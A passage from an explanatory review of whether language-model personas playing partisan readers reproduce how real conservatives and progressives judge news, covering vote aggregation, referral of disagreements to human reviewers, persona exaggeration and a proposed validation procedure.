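The feminist literary critic came last of the 31. Upravitelev and colleagues point out that its readings may have been valid but missing from the benchmark's answers. A majority vote discards an unusual reading whether it is mistaken or perceptive, and researchers often use several lenses to find unusual readings.

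A different weakness of averaging is that it keeps any bias the models share. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) showed this without personas in *Wisdom from Diversity*. They had 18 models judge whether headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping groups, such as men and women. The models found genuine good news about white people more believable than genuine good news about African Americans, and averaging eight models left a gap of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of several biased scores has the average of their biases, so only opposite biases cancel out, and these models made much the same mistakes. Pairs of models averaged 0.855 on a measure of overlap where 1 is the maximum, while pairs of people averaged 0.387.

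When Abels and Lenaerts learned separate weights for each kind of headline, groups that combined people with the strongest models were right 81.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.2 percent for the strongest models alone and 74.9 percent for people alone. Learning such weights requires known correct answers. Abels and Lenaerts knew which headlines were genuine, but a moderator has no such answer for a comment that progressives and conservatives read differently.

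Atil and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate answer key for each group, such as Black women or white men, based on labels from members of that group. For each group, they trained a small program to combine the answers from four prompts, which did better overall than voting. This produces up to eight predictions about a single post. A platform can use them to see which groups would probably take offence, but it still has to decide how much weight to give each group's reaction.

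Opposed lenses usually run on a single model, and evidence is mixed on whether this limits their benefit. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which deliberation improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of identical ones. By contrast, *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) found that when one model answered several interpretations of a question, a vote across those answers mostly matched or beat the best interpretation, while votes across models mostly landed between the best and worst model. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gave agents value profiles drawn from human surveys, which made their starting views more varied than those of human groups but didn't improve the quality of their deliberation.

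Equal weights may also be a mistake if one role is weaker. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that balanced pooling helps when the members are about equally good and make different mistakes. When one was much better, the weaker one helped only if its weight was small, between a twelfth and a sixth. If a model plays conservatives badly, the weighting that gives the most accurate labels might give the conservative reader almost no influence, which would defeat the purpose of including one.

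### Sending disagreements to a person

Split votes help to identify doubtful cases. In Upravitelev and colleagues' experiment, the personas were wrong much more often about stories on which their answers varied (the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.61), so disagreement is a sensible reason to have a person review the case.

The number of referrals depends on how much disagreement triggers one. At least one of Llama 3.1 70B's 400 personas disagreed with the others on 96 percent of Civelli and colleagues' political statements, so a platform that referred every split in a panel that large would refer nearly everything. Agreement between two personas from different corners implies that they would disagree on roughly 29 percent of the political statements (kappa 0.41) and about 7 percent of general posts (kappa 0.84). Two personas from the same corner would still disagree on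 about 20 percent of the political statements, so many referrals would come from ordinary variation between personas rather than ideological differences.

Human reviewers have political leanings too. On Chang's 31 articles, Democrats' and Republicans' ratings differed by an average of almost one step on a five-step scale. If the newspaper sends the diner comment to one reviewer, the outcome may depend on who is on shift. It could send the comment to a reviewer from each side, but if they disagree, it still needs a rule for breaking the tie.

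## Do instructed personas read as real partisans do?

A newspaper without a conservative reviewer for the diner comment could have a language model review it using a conservative persona. The newspaper might want a prediction of how conservative readers would react to the comment, or it might want objections based on conservative political thought, whether or not many readers would raise them.

These uses need different standards. A conservative objection that the wage story leaves out the councillors who voted no can be sound even if few conservative readers would notice the omission. Hu and Collier (2024) similarly argue in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that a persona prompt may be enough to make a model's output more varied, but that a faithful simulation of people needs thorough validation.

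Kang and colleagues gave their personas an age, a race and an income typical of each party, and they need those personas to resemble voters. This resemblance matters less in NewsLens, where the analysts mostly need to argue well.

### How people rated 10,502 articles

*Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016) provides a human benchmark. In the study, 749 Americans judged 10,502 political articles that 15 news sites published in 2013. Two people judged each article, and only one of them saw the outlet's name. Each rated how positive or negative the article was towards Democrats and, separately, towards Republicans. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

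The *New York Times* averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11, a small gap on a scale where neighbouring answers to each question were 0.5 apart. Scandals were the main exception. Articles about Democratic scandals leaned right and articles about Republican scandals leaned left, even when the outlet leaned the other way, since a report of misconduct makes a party look bad whoever publishes it. The outlets also covered different scandals. Almost 10 percent of Fox's political articles were about Democratic scandals and 1.5 percent were about Republican ones. At the *Times*, each made up 4 percent.

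The judges' party did not correlate with their ratings. Yet the partisan labels Chang used came from the same study, and across 619 scandal articles each side saw coverage of its own party's scandals as about one step more negative than the other side did. Both results can be true, because scandals are a small part of political news and a gap confined to them would barely affect the overall correlation.

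This pattern fits the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans to see coverage as biased against their own side. Kang and colleagues found the opposite with their personas: Republican personas scored the treatment of Trump as more favourable than Democratic personas did. Broadcasts from 2020 and scandal articles from 2013 are too different to compare directly, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that the personas were scoring Trump rather than the coverage of him.

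### How little a reader's background explains

Hu and Collier examined ten datasets in which several people had labelled the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The annotators' recorded traits explained at most 10.6 percent of the variation in the labels, and under 5 percent in seven datasets. These traits included age, gender and, in some datasets, political attitudes. In a survey about the 2012 presidential election, by contrast, people's traits and attitudes explained 72 percent of the variation in their votes.

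These figures describe people, but they also limit what a persona prompt can achieve. If an annotator's traits hardly predict their labels, a model given only those traits can't predict the labels much better. Hu and Collier found that adding the traits to the prompt usually helped a little and sometimes hurt. In one toxicity dataset, GPT-4's predictions accounted for 56 percent of the variation without the traits and 53 percent with them. On survey questions, one of the best models captured 81 percent of what a simple statistical model could predict from people's traits. But persona prompts achieved almost nothing on questions where the traits explained less than a tenth of the variation.

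A model can therefore predict votes well, as GPT-3 did in Argyle and colleagues' test of algorithmic fidelity, and still predict poorly how the same voters read a text. Party might matter more for news about a candidate than for the texts in these datasets, many of which weren't about party politics.

Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, compared personas with particular annotators. They gave Llama 2 13B demographic descriptions of six people who had labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit for hate speech, and of eight who had labelled about 4,000 conversations for abuse towards chatbots. On the tweets, the people agreed with one another only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35). Their personas agreed more, with an alpha of 0.58 to 0.81 depending on the temperature setting. On the conversations, the people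 had an alpha of 0.65 and the personas 0.60 to 0.91, and the personas agreed less than the people only at the highest temperature.

The personas also resembled the wrong people. In the chatbot data, seven of the eight annotators were closest to the same persona, a white British woman, and six of the eight personas were not the closest match for any annotator. In the Brexit data, the persona of a male Muslim migrant resembled two annotators from the group with a Western background.

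Some of this mismatch may come from the instructions. One Brexit prompt asked whether a tweet expressed "hate towards Brexit", which isn't the same as hate speech in a tweet about Brexit. The model was also small and already old by 2025.

### Softened headlines

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, compared simulated conservatives with real ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotive words with milder ones in ten MSNBC opinion headlines that conservatives had rated as especially untrustworthy. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act". Then 176 American conservatives rated ten headlines each, some original and some softened. For each person, the researchers created a simulated reader with the same age, gender, race, trust in the media and strength of conservative identity, and showed it the same versions.

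The table shows how much the softer wording changed the ratings, on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Conservatives | Simulated conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 |
| Open to considering the view | +0.04 | +0.29 |

The changes among simulated conservatives were all statistically significant, while none of the changes among real conservatives were. Five other models, including GPT-5, gave the same result as o3-mini.

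When another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the softened one slightly less biased, at 59.4 instead of 63.1 out of 100. But the softening made no clear difference to people who saw only one version. This is a reason for caution with systems such as NewsLens, whose analysts list loaded phrases, because a persona may detect real differences in wording but greatly overestimate how much they matter to the readers it represents.

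Having recently seen a headline's topic in the news increased real readers' trust in it more than anything else did, but it also had almost no effect on the simulated readers. An increase of one standard deviation in this familiarity raised real readers' trust by 0.87 points and simulated readers' trust by 0.03, although the prompts included each person's familiarity with each headline.

In a second experiment, o3-mini reframed the headlines more thoroughly, and real conservatives did find them more trustworthy. The simulated readers' responses generally shifted in the right direction, but sometimes too far. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would react badly, but real liberals did not.

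The conservatives in the first experiment weren't typical, since 43 percent had a graduate or professional degree. But each simulated reader was matched to one of these people, so the unusual sample can't easily explain why the simulated and real readers responded so differently.

### Parties too far apart and too uniform

Personas can misrepresent both the average member of a party and how much members differ. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured both errors in recent models. They gave the models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents, then compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The table covers a survey on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care. Each figure is a multiple of the human value, so 1 is a perfect match.

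| Model | Gap between the parties | Spread within a party | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 1.73 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 2.80 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 4.65 |

The high correlations mean that a simulated person who took the liberal side on climate nearly always took it on veterans' care too, while real people often mix liberal and conservative views. GPT-6.1-Sol's personas were the most exaggerated, perhaps partly because the test had it answer every question in one reply.

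The two errors compound. Suppose real Democrats and Republicans average one point apart on a seven-point question, and opinions within each party have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the parties are the same size, the variance between them is 0.5² = 0.25 and the variance within them is 1.5² = 2.25, so party explains 0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 10 percent of the total. If a model doubles the gap and halves the spread, party explains 1 ÷ 1.5625 = 64 percent. If opinions within each party follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the real Republicans are to the left of the average Democrat, but fewer than one in 200 of the simulated ones are.

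Telling a model to be less stereotypical, or raising its temperature, isn't a good remedy. Bang and colleagues found that these changes mostly made each persona's answers more random. With Qwen, the personas' answers were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent when repeated as those of real people asked again after ten days. Their own method gives each persona lasting quirks, such as a low interest in politics or a more liberal view than its party's on one issue. This made answers much more stable, but the errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

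These are survey answers, and personas that hold exaggerated opinions won't necessarily give exaggerated readings of news.

The wording of a persona can cause some of the exaggeration. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from the answers of American survey respondents and let them interact on a simulated version of Twitter. They described a persona as hating any group or politician that the respondent had rated at 10 or less out of 100. With these full descriptions, the two parties' networks were almost completely separate. Removing a few openly partisan statements from the descriptions brought the number of ties between the parties close to the number in real political networks, although the personas kept their ideology and the issues they cared about. Adding non-political interests didn't help.

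Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records where people stand on a subject but often not how much they care about it, and a persona prompt turns each answer into an instruction that always applies. The NewsLens prompt for a "Right-wing Conservative political analyst" goes further by describing only the persona's politics. That may be fine for applying conservative arguments, but most conservative readers aren't political analysts.

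Personas may also overemphasise what they oppose. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) gave models individualist or collectivist personas and measured their agreement with statements of both outlooks. On average, agreement with the opposing values fell about three times as much as agreement with the persona's own values rose. Democratic and Republican personas gave a similar result. Part of the imbalance could be a ceiling effect, if the models already agreed with most of a persona's own values. Still, when a conservative persona's reading of a text consists mainly of attacks on progressives, this imbalance may be part of the reason.

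A caricature can still be more accurate than what people already believe about their opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that 248 Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. The Democratic and Republican chatbots both gave more extreme answers than real partisans, but the Republican chatbot's answers were far closer to Republicans' views than the Democrats' guesses were. A progressive editor might therefore learn something from a conservative persona, even if a researcher shouldn't report its answers as conservative opinion.

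### Model explanations and human judges

Asking people whether they agree with a model's reading, as a way of checking it, may influence their answer. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 Americans labelled short news extracts as left, centre or right. They then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in three points, and could change their answer. GPT-4o had no political persona.

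People changed 51 of their 372 judgements. The rate was 20 percent after a detailed explanation and 8 percent after a brief one. Where they had at first disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its label in 32 of 76 cases after a detailed explanation and in 10 of 68 after a brief one. Average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, and it rose about as much when GPT-4o's label contradicted the outlet's published rating as when the two matched.

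The participants' labels matched the outlets' ratings 47 percent of the time both before and after they saw GPT-4o's answer, so by that standard they became no more accurate. An outlet's rating may be wrong for a particular extract, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. Nobody reconsidered the extracts without AI help, so a second reading alone may have raised confidence somewhat. But the difference between brief and detailed explanations suggests that a fuller argument persuades more people, whether or not it is right.

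The participants' party didn't predict their first judgements, which agrees with Budak and colleagues' result. But only 21 of the participants were Republicans, so Wang and colleagues could easily have missed a difference.

### What a left–right scale leaves out

Budak and colleagues warn that an article can argue for a liberal or conservative position without favouring either party. The wage story, for example, names no party, so it might score as neutral on their two questions even if its framing favoured employers.

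Outside the United States, "liberal" and "conservative" may be the wrong categories. RT, the Russian state's international broadcaster, is hard to place on a scale from one to the other. A researcher might class it as conservative because the Russian government promotes nationalism and traditional values, but RT's coverage of Ukraine serves that government, and American conservatives disagree about the war. If RT then raised the average manipulation score of "conservative" outlets, the cause might be state control, which the scale doesn't measure.

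A similar problem arises with the Indian article that Bose analysed. A supporter of India's governing party and a supporter of Congress could both approve of the strikes on Pakistan and still disagree about whether the article treats the opposition as disloyal. The NewsLens analysts had generic left-wing and right-wing roles, and the right-wing one defended Congress, a party to the left of the government. A reader who took this defence as the view of the Indian right would be misled.

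Even human judges can find the labels hard to apply to foreign news. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, where only about six people judged each extract, agreement was worse than chance (−0.15) for coverage of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán's visit to Kyiv. Foreign news isn't always a problem, though, since agreement was perfect for coverage of a United Nations court's ruling on Israeli settlements.

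Researchers can name local positions in the prompt, such as "a Congress voter" or "a Sweden Democrat", but they can't assume the model will portray them accurately. Nearly all the datasets Hu and Collier found came from the United States, and they could only speculate about other countries. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) found partisan bias in more than 91 percent of responses from each of six models, so a local label may produce a stereotype of the party instead of an accurate picture of its voters.

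### Validating a persona's reading

A researcher who wants conservative arguments about an article should first check every quotation and reported omission against the text. Several conservatives who know the subject should then judge whether they would accept each objection. After these checks, the researcher can report "a conservative objection to the article", but not "how conservatives read it".

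Testing the second claim requires a sample of real conservatives from the country concerned, and of progressives if the researcher wants to compare the two sides. They should read the same articles and answer the same questions as the personas before they see any of the model's output, because Wang and colleagues' participants moved towards the explanations they were shown.

Bang and colleagues' use of two separate human samples is worth copying, because even a perfect simulation would differ a little from any one sample. The default reading should be included too, to test whether the persona improves on it. Suppose readers rate how unfair the wage story is to conservatives, from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

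| Source | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 conservatives | 42 | 22 |
| Another 50 conservatives | 45 | 21 |
| Default reading, repeated | 35 | 4 |
| 50 varied conservative personas | 78 | 8 |

The human samples differ by 3 points, and their combined average is 43.5. The default reading is off by 8.5 points and the personas' readings by 34.5, so the researcher would predict conservatives' readings better without a persona. The personas' readings are also far too similar to one another.

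The test needs many articles, because personas could be right about one by luck. The researcher should calculate the gap between real progressives and conservatives on each article and see whether the personas' gap is large on the same articles. Personas that are always 30 points apart would fail this test even if real partisans were 30 points apart on average. The articles should include both scandals and routine news, since Budak's and Chang's results suggest that party matters much more for scandals.

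The researcher should also repeat the readings with reworded instructions, and remove statements from the persona one at a time to find any that produce most of the effect. Using Feroz and Kunst's method, the researcher can change the wording of some articles and see whether the personas and the people react to the same changes.

All this should come before the researcher runs the model on the full collection. Dutta and colleagues checked GPT-4o against their human raters before using its scores for 86,131 television segments to train a smaller model. They checked a default reading, so a study of partisan personas would need to repeat the check for each party. If the personas fail, the researcher can still publish the objections they produce as arguments, as long as the report doesn't attribute them to voters.
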